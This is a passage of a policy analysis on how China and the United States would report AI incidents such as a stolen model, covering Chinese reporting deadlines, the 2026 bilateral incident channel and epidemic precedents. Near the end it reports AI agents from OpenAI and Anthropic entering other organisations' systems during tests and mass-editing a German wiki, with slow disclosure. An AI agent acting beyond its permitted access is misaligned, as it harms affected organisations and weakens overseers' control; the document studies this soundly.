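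The thresholds also seem to measure harm to China. If the thieves used the model only against hospitals in Brazil, the damage might not raise the incident's grade.

Governments have similar discretion when they decide whether to notify WHO of an outbreak, and officials in Wuhan greatly reduced the case count by defining cases narrowly. For AI incidents, the discretion belongs to a private company that could lose customers and investors by reporting. A clause in the National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 partly offsets this by requiring those responsible to immediately report any event that might develop into a major or particularly major emergency, whatever its current grade.

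### Five hours to Beijing

The deadlines depend on who runs the affected system. The table combines Mayer Brown's summary with the translation in China Law Library's *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*.

| Operator | First report | Time limit | Onward to the national CAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical information infrastructure | The responsible department and the police | 1 hour | 30 minutes, if major or worse |
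| Central government bodies and their affiliates | Their own cyberspace office | 2 hours | 1 hour, if major or worse |
| All others | The provincial CAC | 4 hours | 1 hour, if major or worse |

The Hangzhou company would probably fall in the last row, unless the authorities had designated its systems as critical infrastructure. It would have to report by 1 p.m., and the national CAC would know by 2 p.m. That is faster than the nine hours allowed for an epidemic under the 2003 regulation, partly because the company reports to the province without going through the county and the city.

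Mayer Brown reads the province's one-hour limit as applying only to major and particularly major incidents, but China Law Library's translation doesn't include that condition. If Mayer Brown is right and a company graded a theft "relatively major", the provincial office could hold the report with no fixed deadline for passing it on.

The first report covers the affected systems, the time and place, the type and severity of the incident, its effects and the steps taken. The company can add the cause, the likely attacker and the weaknesses the attacker used within 24 hours, according to China Law Library, or "promptly", according to Mayer Brown. Beijing could therefore have some of the technical detail foreign hospitals would need to protect themselves by Tuesday afternoon. A full review is due within 30 days of the incident's end.

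The company would also have other reporting duties on Monday. It must report a suspected crime to the police immediately and meet any requirements of its industry regulator. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) has its own trial emergency plan for data security incidents, which covers illegally obtained data. If the matter involves state secrets, the company must follow separate rules, and the CAC's timetable may not apply.

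China's deadlines are strict by international standards. According to Zhang and colleagues, California gives large AI developers 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and from January 2027 New York will allow 72 hours. A voluntary European Union code allows two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. All three allow more time than China does, but they apply specifically to advanced AI.

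Strict deadlines have not guaranteed fast reporting in China. The nine-hour limit for reporting epidemics had been in force for almost ten years when H7N9 appeared, but Shanghai still took 24 days to report it to Beijing.

### What Alibaba Cloud learned

In an epidemic, doctors see the first cases, and if one hospital doesn't report them, patients may still turn up at another. If an AI model is stolen, the company may be the only one to know. Its engineers can fix the security flaw the thieves used, and nobody outside would notice the theft until the copies caused damage.

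To discourage concealment, the rules impose heavier penalties on a company that reports late, falsely or not at all if serious harm follows, and on the people responsible. A company that took reasonable precautions and reported promptly may get a lighter penalty or none. This gives managers a good reason to report promptly, but much less reason to come forward once a report is late. Critics saw the same problem in the penalties introduced after SARS.

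Employees can also report incidents without going through their managers. The CAC runs a telephone hotline, 12387, and the Emergency Response Law, revised in 2024, requires anyone who discovers an emergency to report it immediately and forbids obstructing other people's reports. Like the doctor's right to use the direct reporting system, these options depend on an employee's willingness to defy an employer.

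A 2021 case provides the best evidence of how officials treat a company that reports a problem to others before telling the government. Chen Zhaojun, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud, found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free program that servers around the world use to record their activity. Alibaba reported it on 24 November to the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains Log4j. MIIT learned of the flaw from a third party on 9 December, according to ZDNet's *Chinese regulators suspend Alibaba Cloud over failure to report Log4j vulnerability*. The flaw became public the same day, according to the Irish NCSC's *Apache Log4j Java Library*.

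Two weeks later, the South China Morning Post reported that MIIT had suspended its partnership with Alibaba Cloud on sharing cyber threat information for six months. Sources close to the ministry also complained that the company had not effectively supported its work on such threats, according to *MIIT suspends Alibaba Cloud as cybersecurity partner* (Ma, 2021).

Rules in force since September 2021 required companies to report a flaw to the product's manufacturer immediately and to the Chinese authorities within two days, according to Infosecurity Magazine. By that account, Alibaba was right to tell Apache first but missed the two-day limit, since the ministry heard of the flaw 15 days after Apache did. Alibaba said it had followed "industry practice" and had not at first realised how serious the flaw was, according to Caixin Global's *Alibaba Concedes It Was Slow to Report Software Bug*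 (2021).

Losing a partnership for six months is a mild penalty, and the ministry's complaint was fair because the flaw also put Chinese networks at risk. MIIT objected to being told late, not to the warning to Apache. Still, other companies could see that following normal practice had not protected one of the country's largest technology firms. A cautious company would now tell the ministry at least as early as it told anyone abroad, and probably earlier. This is an inference from a single case, and no study shows how companies' behaviour changed.

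The 2021 rules do leave one way for information to get out of China quickly. If the thieves in Hangzhou had got in through a flaw in foreign software, the company could warn the software's maker on Monday. Engineers abroad could then have useful technical information before any foreign government knew about the stolen model.

### Who may announce it

Under the National Emergency Response Plan, local authorities should promptly publish brief information about an emergency. If a major emergency causes heavy casualties or has a large social impact, the provincial leadership or the central department in charge makes the announcement. When the national government takes over the response, a national command body makes the announcements, or the Party's Central Propaganda Department organises them with the lead department. For a cyber incident, the lead department is the Party's cyberspace office,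 which is the same body as the CAC.

This is close to the system for epidemics, in which officials decide when the public hears. The plan names no role for the company. Unlike the 2003 epidemic regulation, it provides for a first press conference, normally within 24 hours. In Hangzhou, that press conference could be held on Tuesday morning, but only if officials treated the theft as an emergency before it had hurt anyone.

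It is uncertain whether they would. The plan lists AI security beside earthquakes and infectious diseases among the things that authorities should monitor, which Zhang and colleagues take as a sign that Chinese leaders are seriously considering AI catastrophes. But none of the plan's four classes of actual emergencies (natural disasters, accidents, public health and social security) mentions AI. Officials would most likely treat the theft as a cybersecurity incident, which the plan counts as an accident.

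An engineer who posted a warning online would run some risk of punishment. The Emergency Response Law punishes people who make up and spread false information about an emergency, or spread it knowing it is false. That wording should protect someone who makes an honest mistake, but the police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang for one.

Chinese agencies can warn the public about AI quickly when they want to. In early 2026, OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, spread through Chinese companies and local governments. The national computer emergency centre warned that OpenClaw could misread instructions and delete emails or important business data, and regulators restricted its use in government offices and state-owned enterprises. These warnings were easy to give because the software was somebody else's and the agencies had no failure of their own to admit.

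### No deadline for telling other countries

The CAC's reporting measures contain no clause on foreign governments or international organisations. The Emergency Response Law has one general article on cooperation and exchange with them, but it sets no deadline and does not require China to notify them of any particular event. The same law does require a local government that expects a major emergency to notify the governments of neighbouring or related areas within China that could be harmed. Hangzhou, for example, would have to warn Shanghai if Shanghai were at risk.

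The emergency plan mentions international cooperation only for rescue teams. The authorities published just its "main contents", so an unpublished part could say more.

The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which TC260 and the national computer emergency centre released in September 2025, contains the nearest thing to a promise of disclosure. In a few places it calls for countries to share information about AI threats as they emerge, according to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025). It also covers loss of human control and suggests "circuit breakers" for extreme situations. But the framework is not binding, and Sheehan and Singer think it is mainly meant for Chinese regulators and developers, not as preparation for any particular international agreement.

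In November 2025, an expert committee of the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises, went further and proposed cross-border early warning and international emergency protocols that could halt a dangerous model's deployment. The official accounts of the conference's main sessions hardly mentioned AI, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. That same month, a think tank under MIIT ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term.

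The missing clause is weak evidence that Beijing would hide an incident. California's law directs companies to report to the state government, and China must notify WHO of an outbreak because a treaty requires it. No such treaty covers AI, so after 2 p.m. on Monday, Beijing would have to make a political decision about whether to tell other countries. The channel that China and the United States agreed to set up in September 2026 might help.

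A national AI law could change this. On 3 November 2026, Wang Ruomeng, an official at the state planning agency, promised faster work on a "basic, comprehensive" law and on safety standards for an AI system's whole life cycle. The State Council first announced plans for an AI law in 2023, and the legislature's later plans were vaguer. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wants the State Council to have the power to suspend dangerous AI projects. That power would let Beijing stop a model quickly but would not require it to explain the decision to anyone abroad.

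## The US-China channel for AI incidents

On 25 September 2026, at the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, China and the United States agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. If it comes into use, Beijing will be able to warn the US government directly about a stolen or uncontrolled model. But by mid-November neither side had said publicly who would staff the channel, what would count as an incident, how soon a warning should come or what should happen after one.

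### Geneva, Beijing and New York

The two governments had held official talks on AI once before, in Geneva in May 2024. The delegations were mismatched, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, because the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that their aims also differed, as China seemed to treat the talks as another way to steady the relationship, much like climate talks, while the Americans saw them as specialised work on risk. The Geneva channel did not continue after the change of government in Washington, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

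Donald Trump's administration showed little interest in AI talks until the spring of 2026, when Anthropic gave a limited release to Mythos, a powerful new model. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that alarm about Mythos in both capitals led to quiet discussions of an emergency channel before Trump's visit to Beijing in May. *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* (Zhu, 2026) says that the two leaders agreed at that summit that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI. Karson and Koh write that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, expected discussions to start within four to eight weeks on a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

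The first formal talks came about four months later. Paul Triolo, a partner at an advisory firm, predicted that a first meeting would at most settle basic terms, such as what counts as a "frontier" model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*.

On Sunday 20 September, Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the talks left out US chip export controls and that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted the proposal. Four days after the meeting, a spokesman for China's Commerce Ministry said it was the two sides' first dialogue on AI under their trade consultations, which were in their eighth round.

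Leaving out chips probably made agreement easier, because it removed the concession China would most obviously have asked for. The link with trade is riskier, because a tariff dispute could stop both sets of talks if the same officials handle tariffs and AI. The leaders extended their trade truce by only two months that week.

### The two texts

The White House published its account late on 25 September, in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the Chinese version the next day, in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), which lists AI seventh of eight items. China's State Council used the ministry's wording, and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes it beside the American text.

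| Point | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | Agreement to establish one for "SI incidents" | Agreement to establish one for "AI incidents" |
| Name of the technology | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | Not mentioned |

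The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese government did not use it in its account of the meeting. The two accounts probably cover the same technology, since "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The difference in wording suggests that the two governments may also describe the same AI incident differently.

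Each text has only one sentence on the channel, and the wording is almost identical. Stan (2026) pointed out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not say what would count as an incident. Berkowitz (2026) wrote in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear what kind of notice each side would give the other. Sun Bingyan, an associate professor at the University of International Relations in Beijing, told ifeng in *围绕AI议题，中美后续沟通重点是什么？* (2026) that the two countries still had to work out which incidents call for prompt contact. Some of these details may be in unpublished documents, since governments tend to keep secret how crisis lines work.

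A June 2026 incident shows why the definition matters. During an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed anyone's individual records. This would probably not count as an incident under Karson and Koh's definition, because it called for no urgent large-scale response, but it would under a definition that included any model acting outside its limits. If a Chinese model did the same thing next year, Beijing could defend either classification.

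### Bessent's speech and the November exchange

Bessent described the channel more fully on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said that Trump and Xi would advance the dialogue when they met the following week during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command", according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

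EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that Bessent said the two countries were still establishing the channel. As the article describes it, each government would swiftly notify the other of a serious incident involving its own models. That would include the theft of a model from the Hangzhou company. It might not include Chinese police discovering a gang misusing an American model, even though Washington would badly want to know.

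The most detailed public agenda came from the Chinese side. Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to Chinese state television, spoke to someone involved in the Chinese negotiations, who said that time had been very short in September and that the two countries planned to take up specific problems in November. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* proposes that the two countries first agree how to grade AI risks, including what counts as a major risk and which model behaviour counts as a serious loss of control. They would then settle which incidents to report, how soon, what information to share and what happens if a government fails to report. Yuyuan Tantian argues that an oral agreement would not be enough, and that without notifications nobody could build a record of cases to learn from. It also calls for China to take a full part in discussions of AI and for other countries to have a say.

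This scheme is stricter than any American official has described, and it goes further on consequences than the International Health Regulations. It is hard to know how seriously to take it, because the account does not speak for the government and Beijing risks little by letting it ask for binding rules that Washington is likely to refuse. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, had already warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", as Stan reported. Even so, American negotiators could hold Beijing to the argument, since a state-linked outlet has publicly accepted that notification needs a deadline.

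It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and according to Caixin's headline on 19 November, Xi told Trump that the two countries should ensure AI always stays under human control. That is a statement of principle, close to the understanding about nuclear weapons that Xi reached with Joe Biden in 2024. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, an opinion article for Caixin on 24 November, Abiri (2026) still described the next dialogue as set for November. Abiri may have been repeating the September announcement, and officials may have talked about AI around the summit without calling it the dialogue. Until one government publishes a contact point, a definition or a deadline, it is safest to treat the channel as agreed but not yet working.

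### The record of earlier lines

China and the United States already have two publicly known crisis lines. They set up a hotline between their capitals in 1998 and added the Defense Telephone Link between their militaries in 2008. Karson and Koh list four occasions when the lines failed. Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, cites one when the defence line reportedly worked.

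| Year | Crisis | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | American bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade | Calls on the hotline went unanswered |
| 2001 | Mid-air collision near Hainan | Calls on the hotline went unanswered |
| 2020 | Chinese fear of a surprise American attack | An American general reportedly used the defence line to reassure his counterpart |
| 2022 | Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan | China left the defence line idle |
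| 2023 | Chinese balloon over the United States | China left the defence line idle |

The list probably makes the record look worse than it is, because it leaves out some successes. As Ruhl notes, most crisis communications are classified, so a call that calmed a crisis may never become public. American officials have good reason, however, to complain about a call that nobody answered.

The failures also differ from the situation an AI channel is meant for. In 1999 and 2022 China was the aggrieved side and stayed silent in protest. Karson and Koh describe the idle line in 2022 as part of a broader signal of displeasure, which included cancelling several military dialogues. A company's loss of a model would not in itself give Beijing a reason to protest. The balloon incident is a closer parallel because the balloon was China's and Beijing had something to explain, but it did not use the line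 to do so.

Even a willing caller would have to wait, because the defence line requires 48 hours' notice to set up a call, according to Karson and Koh. In the Hangzhou example, the national internet regulator should hear of the theft by 2 p.m. on Monday. A call requested then would take place on Wednesday afternoon, by which time the thieves could have copied the model to servers in a dozen countries. The September summit produced a promise of a memorandum on military crisis communication, but neither the Chinese text nor ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) indicates that it will shorten the wait.

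Contact between technical agencies has sometimes gone better. When the heads of the US and Chinese disease control centres spoke by phone on 4 January 2020, the call may have conveyed little new information, but the agencies already knew each other, and no leader had to decide there was a crisis before they could talk.

### Two designs from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy

Karson and Koh's design for a channel, published after the May summit, tries to avoid the failures of the older lines. It has four main features:

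- **Voluntary.** Neither government takes on an enforceable duty, so neither can use the channel to win concessions.
- **Narrow.** Officials exchange technical facts about dangers both countries share, such as malfunctions, loss of control, theft by third parties and misuse by non-state actors. They do not use the channel to assign blame, trade intelligence or argue about AI policy.
- **Civilian.** The State Department would run the American end with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which has testing agreements with the leading American developers. The foreign ministry, the CAC or both would run the Chinese end.
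- **In routine use.** The two ends exchange ordinary messages regularly, so that staff know each other and the procedure before an emergency.

The choice of which Chinese agency hosts the line would affect how long notification takes. Under China's domestic rules, the CAC is the central body told of most AI incidents, so hosting the line there would avoid a handover to the foreign ministry. Karson and Koh hope that the CAC could also pass notices to technical staff abroad without first sending them up the political chain. China's record makes this doubtful. In January 2020, government laboratories that had finished sequencing the genome had to wait for the National Health Commission's approval to publish it, and a warning to Washington about a stolen model would be far more sensitive. Hosting the line at the CAC is more likely to provide a few hours of clearer explanation once the leaders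 have agreed to call.

The narrow scope also has a drawback. Karson and Koh would send clearly hostile acts by a state through other channels, which is sensible, because nobody reports an attack to the suspected attacker. But on the first day of a theft, the company does not know who the thief is. If Chinese investigators suspected American intelligence, they would be unlikely to use the channel until someone had ruled out the United States. They might have that suspicion in exactly the cases where the theft was most skilful.

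Godek and Elmgren propose the institute's second, broader design in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*. It is a standing dialogue that would develop shared definitions, exchange information routinely, set notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. Their model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two militaries discuss safety at sea. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups on military and civilian questions, which would include technical officials, companies and cybersecurity specialists.

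The review of past incidents is the most useful addition because it is the only part of either design that could give foreign engineers technical detail after the first warning. However, a larger dialogue gives an angry government more meetings to cancel. Godek and Elmgren answer that such talks have lasted when meetings were regular, the scope stayed narrow and both sides saw value in them. Covering military and civilian AI in the same dialogue makes it harder to keep the scope narrow.

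### Compared with the International Health Regulations

China's promise on AI incidents so far rests on one sentence, whereas a treaty with defined tests and time limits requires it to report outbreaks.

| Feature | International Health Regulations | AI incident channel, as published |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | "Yes" to any two of four questions | "AI incidents", undefined |
| Deadline | 48 hours to assess, then 24 to notify | None; Bessent spoke of swift notice |
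| Reports from third parties | WHO may use them after asking the government | Nothing published |
| Verification | 24 hours to answer WHO's request; no inspection without consent | Nothing published |
| Confidentiality | WHO normally keeps early notices from other countries | Nothing published |
| Penalty | None | None |
| Membership | Most of the world's countries | China and the United States |

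Adding a trigger and a deadline would make the channel much more like the Regulations, but might not change its results much. In 2013 and 2020, China gave notice later than the Regulations' limits suggest it should have, and it faced no consequences. A published deadline would mainly help officials in Beijing who already wanted to call.

A bigger difference is that AI has no neutral body like WHO, which could ask China what was happening after news of the outbreak leaked from Wuhan in December 2019. If American intelligence agencies or companies noticed a Chinese model attacking networks, Washington could use the channel to ask about it. This may be the channel's best use, because a specific question is harder to ignore than a general duty to volunteer bad news. In 2023, China answered WHO's formal question about childhood pneumonia within about a day. But the Regulations require governments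 to answer such questions from WHO, and the channel's published terms do not require a reply.

Confidentially telling a rival about an incident carries risks that telling WHO does not, because WHO has no army and no competing industry. A Chinese official who reported a stolen model to Washington would be admitting to China's main competitor that a leading company had poor security, and perhaps revealing what the model could do. The United States might look for the same weakness elsewhere or cite the theft to argue for tighter export controls. But only one government would hear the news, so the company's customers and investors might never learn of it. If an incident was embarrassing but had not yet hurt anyone abroad, I would expect Beijing to decide that the risks of telling a rival outweighed the benefit of confidentiality, and to wait.

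Other countries would receive no direct warning through this channel. Australia was not part of any such arrangement when the OpenAI model entered its health statistics service, and it would not be part of this one. If copies of the Hangzhou model attacked hospitals in Brazil, doctors there would depend on Beijing to warn Brazil separately or on Washington to pass the warning on.

### What to expect from it

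In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article described by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche objects that the two countries lack shared criteria for giving notice and a shared understanding of how to respond. One could then mistake a technical accident for an attack even after a call. Distrust makes this worse. Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings, thinks cooperation might have to begin with technical information that reveals nothing sensitive. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. The Geneva talks ended with the administration that had started them, and a channel that two leaders agreed to at a summit could also end when one of them leaves office.

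Supporters mostly accept that the two countries distrust each other and argue that this is a reason for the channel. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, writes that practical cooperation should exist alongside competition, and finds it remarkable that the two leading AI powers went more than two years without official talks. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, sees the working-level contacts agreed in September as an attempt to make stability depend less on the two leaders. Karson and Koh add that a voluntary line requires almost nothing from either side, and that neither can use it as leverage if both fear the same incidents about equally.

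There is some evidence of such shared fear. Mythos worried officials in both capitals, and Xi told Trump in September that the two countries could work together to guard against the misuse of AI. But misuse by criminals or terrorists is the easiest fear for the two governments to share, because neither has to admit a mistake. Beijing would have to admit one if it disclosed that a Chinese model was out of control.

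LaRoche's objection also suggests when Beijing would be most likely to call. If stolen copies of a Chinese model began attacking American hospitals, investigators might trace them to Hangzhou and conclude that China was responsible. Beijing would then have a strong reason to tell Washington quickly, through the channel, that it had lost the model. It would have no such reason to report a theft that Washington had not noticed, and nothing published so far would oblige it to.

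## How far epidemics are a guide to AI incidents

After health workers first noticed each disease, China took 58 days to notify WHO of SARS, 33 days for H7N9 and ten for COVID-19. The table's last column tracks the separate news that COVID-19 was spreading between people.

| Delay | SARS | H7N9 | COVID-19: the outbreak | COVID-19: spread between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal delay | About 36 days | 24 days | 6 days | Up to 16 days |
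| Notification delay | 22 days | 9 days | 4 days | 6 days |
| Data delay | 65 to 69 days (investigation report) | 2 days (genome) | 9 days (genome) | 17 to at least 26 days (patient data) |

The first notice came sooner each time, but this may not show steady improvement, because the short delays for COVID-19 followed a leak on social media. The more damaging news about transmission took longer to come out.

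China disclosed information quickly when it didn't embarrass anyone powerful or give other countries much reason to restrict travel. Officials released the H7N9 genome in two days and answered WHO about childhood pneumonia in about one. China was also quick when outsiders already had some of the information. Wuhan published its first bulletin within a day of the leak, and the official laboratories released their sequences about a day after Holmes posted one.

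China was slow to disclose when the news threatened careers, a political meeting or the government's reputation, and outsiders could not yet prove it. This happened with Beijing's military hospitals in March 2003 and Wuhan in mid-January 2020. Shanghai's 24-day delay with H7N9 fits less well, because laboratory work explains much of it. Still, the political damage the news would do and the chance of exposure predict China's speed better than the reporting deadlines in force at the time.

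### Drexel and Kelley's argument

Drexel and Kelley (2023) argued in the *Foreign Affairs* article "China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe" that Beijing would handle an AI accident as badly as it had handled epidemics. Both worked at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

Drexel and Kelley argue that because the Chinese state suppresses news of disasters, the public cannot demand changes and officials feel little pressure to learn. They call this "disaster amnesia". After two high-speed trains collided near Wenzhou in 2011, for example, the government announced reforms and buried the wreckage. They add that people who hear little about accidents become optimistic about technology. In a 2022 Ipsos survey, nearly four in five Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35% of Americans. The leadership also wants to overtake the United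 States, and a challenger usually accepts more risk than the country in front. When something goes wrong, they argue, officials hide it from their superiors to protect their jobs, and a manageable accident becomes a catastrophe.

The claim that China forgets the lessons of its disasters is too strong for epidemics. After SARS, China rewrote its reporting rules and built the direct reporting system, and several doctors in Wuhan thought of SARS within days of seeing the new disease. Drexel and Kelley counter that China spent $850 million on preventing another SARS cover-up and still had one. They are partly right, but they leave out H7N9, which is the best evidence that the reforms worked. Their examples of buried lessons are more convincing for industrial accidents, which may be more relevant to AI companies than epidemics are.

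The survey provides little evidence about disclosure, because people can be hopeful about a technology and still want to hear when it fails. In the later *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*, Kelley accepted that optimism alone does not make China more dangerous. She put more weight on the causes of that optimism, including weak safety habits and the absence of lessons in the Chinese media.

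National ambition mainly affects how often accidents happen. It affects disclosure only indirectly, because a government that has staked its prestige on AI loses more by admitting a failure. Leading in AI does not protect a country from accidents either. Drexel and Kelley also warned that the United States faced a high risk of damaging failures, and American developers had several in 2026.

The last step, about officials hiding bad news, has the most evidence. Besides SARS and COVID-19, the article cites the contaminated blood trade of the 1990s, which gave at least a million people HIV. Local officials suppressed reports for years, and many of them were promoted. But fear of superiors explains only the internal delay. After 14 January 2020 the central government knew that the virus might be spreading between people and chose to keep quiet, so it must have had a different motive.

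Drexel and Kelley also answered two objections. The first was that China regulates AI more heavily than the United States. They replied that much of this regulation exists to keep companies obedient and control information. That was a fair description in 2023, but the incident rules of 2025 deal with system failures and set deadlines in hours. The second objection was that Chinese models were behind. Their reply, which has held up better, was that anyone can steal or copy a strong model and strip out its safety features.

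They advised the United States to monitor Chinese AI laboratories for accidents, as it has done with Chinese reactors and biological laboratories. That advice can be sound even if part of their argument is wrong. If Beijing moves faster once outsiders know something, outside monitoring should shorten the delay even if Chinese officials have learned a great deal since SARS.

### Reasons to expect better

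On paper, China's reforms since 2003 have given hospitals a shorter reporting route to Beijing, and its newer incident rules set tight deadlines for AI companies. Chinese interest in the most extreme AI risks has also grown. In the 2023 interview, Drexel said that China's writers on AI safety seemed peripheral. *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026) describes six days of discussions about loss of control with Chinese researchers, officials and company representatives in Shanghai and Beijing, and concludes that there was a basis for structured dialogue. Kelly, a former FBI agent who served on the National Security Council staff, presented a method for spotting early signs that people were losing control of an AI system.

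All three had gone to China to argue for engagement. They name no Chinese official and report no commitment. A government can also take a danger seriously without telling foreigners about it, as China did when it secretly ordered preparations for a pandemic on 14 January 2020.

A shared interest in early warning is a better argument. EconoTimes reported that Bessent described the new dialogue as a way to manage shared risks and misunderstandings, though he acknowledged that the two countries' interests may diverge. Each government would like to hear about the other's accidents, but reporting its own puts it at a disadvantage, so it has reason to do so mainly if it expects warnings in return. That kind of exchange works well for frequent events, such as ships passing too close to each other. If a serious AI incident happens only once every few years, each side has few chances to punish the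 other for keeping quiet.

### The Taishan fuel rods

A 2021 problem at the Taishan nuclear plant in Guangdong is one case outside health to compare with the epidemics. Radioactive gas built up inside a reactor because several fuel rods had damaged casings. The French utility EDF owned 30% of the plant and most of Framatome, which designed the reactor.

Framatome contacted the US Department of Energy in late May and warned it on 8 June of an "imminent radiological threat", according to a CNN report carried in WTOP's *US assessing reported leak at Chinese nuclear power facility* (2021). When CNN published the story in mid-June, the plant's operator said that radiation levels around the plant were normal. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations nuclear watchdog, then contacted its Chinese counterpart, CGTN (2021) reported. On 16 June China's nuclear regulator estimated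 that about five of more than 60,000 fuel rods were damaged and denied having relaxed the radiation limits outside the plant, according to World Nuclear News' *Fuel failure confirmed at Taishan 1*. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International noted that China gave the IAEA an account the same day.

This episode may be less significant than it seems. Framatome needed a waiver from American export rules before it could help, and an imminent radiological threat was one of only two grounds for a waiver, so it had a reason to use alarming language. American officials did not think the plant was in crisis. Nuclear Engineering International wrote that CNN had provoked "a storm in a teacup". China said no radiation escaped, and if that is true, China may not have had to notify anyone.

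But the fault was serious enough that EDF, after a board meeting on 22 July, said its own procedures would have led it to shut down such a reactor in France (World Nuclear News, *CGN takes Taishan 1 offline following fuel failure*). The Chinese operator announced on 30 July that it was taking the reactor offline (Nuclear Engineering International, *Unit 1 of China's Taishan NPP taken off line for repair*).

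The timing resembles that of the epidemics. EDF had known about the fuel rod problem since October 2020, according to the Oman Observer's *China admits fuel rod damage at nuclear plant*, but the Chinese regulator gave no public explanation until foreign journalists had reported the problem. It then gave a reassuring one within days. EDF also said that it had learned of the gas build-up only on 12 June, nine days after Framatome formally told Washington about it, so information evidently moved slowly inside the French group as well.

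The world heard about Taishan because a foreign company had technical data and needed American permission to act on it. Few foreign companies are likely to have that kind of access to a leading Chinese AI developer.

### How long American developers took

In 2026, AI agents from the American developers OpenAI and Anthropic got into other organisations' computer systems during internal tests. OpenAI's agents also took over pages of a German wiki. As far as anyone knows, these events endangered no lives, so they do not count as serious AI incidents. But they show that disclosure can come late even where Chinese secrecy law does not apply.

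| Incident | When it happened | Developer found out | Affected organisations heard from the developer | Public heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models | 8 to 13 July | 19 to 20 July | By 21 July | 16 July, from Hugging Face |
| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | 23 to 24 July | 27 July (one not reached) | 30 July |
| OpenAI: Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September, from the prime minister |
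| OpenAI: German wiki | About two months, into June | Weeks before September, according to staff | Not known | Early September, from the press |

OpenAI's fastest disclosure was over the Hugging Face attack, for which it claimed responsibility two days after an internal alert, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face had already announced the breach by then. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had received an earlier alert about its agents, on 27 June, and that staff had decided they did not need to stop the test.

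Anthropic notified the organisations three days after it had identified all three incidents, and told the public after six. But the earliest incident was about three months old, and the company began looking only after OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the two organisations the company had managed to reach had noticed nothing.

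The Australian case was the slowest. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August but waited at least 29 days to email the agency that runs the portal. The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where nobody saw it until the next day. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email arrived. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese then told the country, as reported in SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). He dated the break-in to 18 June, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). The difference in dates probably comes from time zones.

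Anyone could edit the German wiki, so the agents' use of it was not a break-in in the ordinary sense. They made more than 15,000 edits, many of them tips on cheating in tests. Unnamed employees said they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet, according to Nolan's *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026). OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. It acknowledged the episode on 5 September, after a news report, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026).

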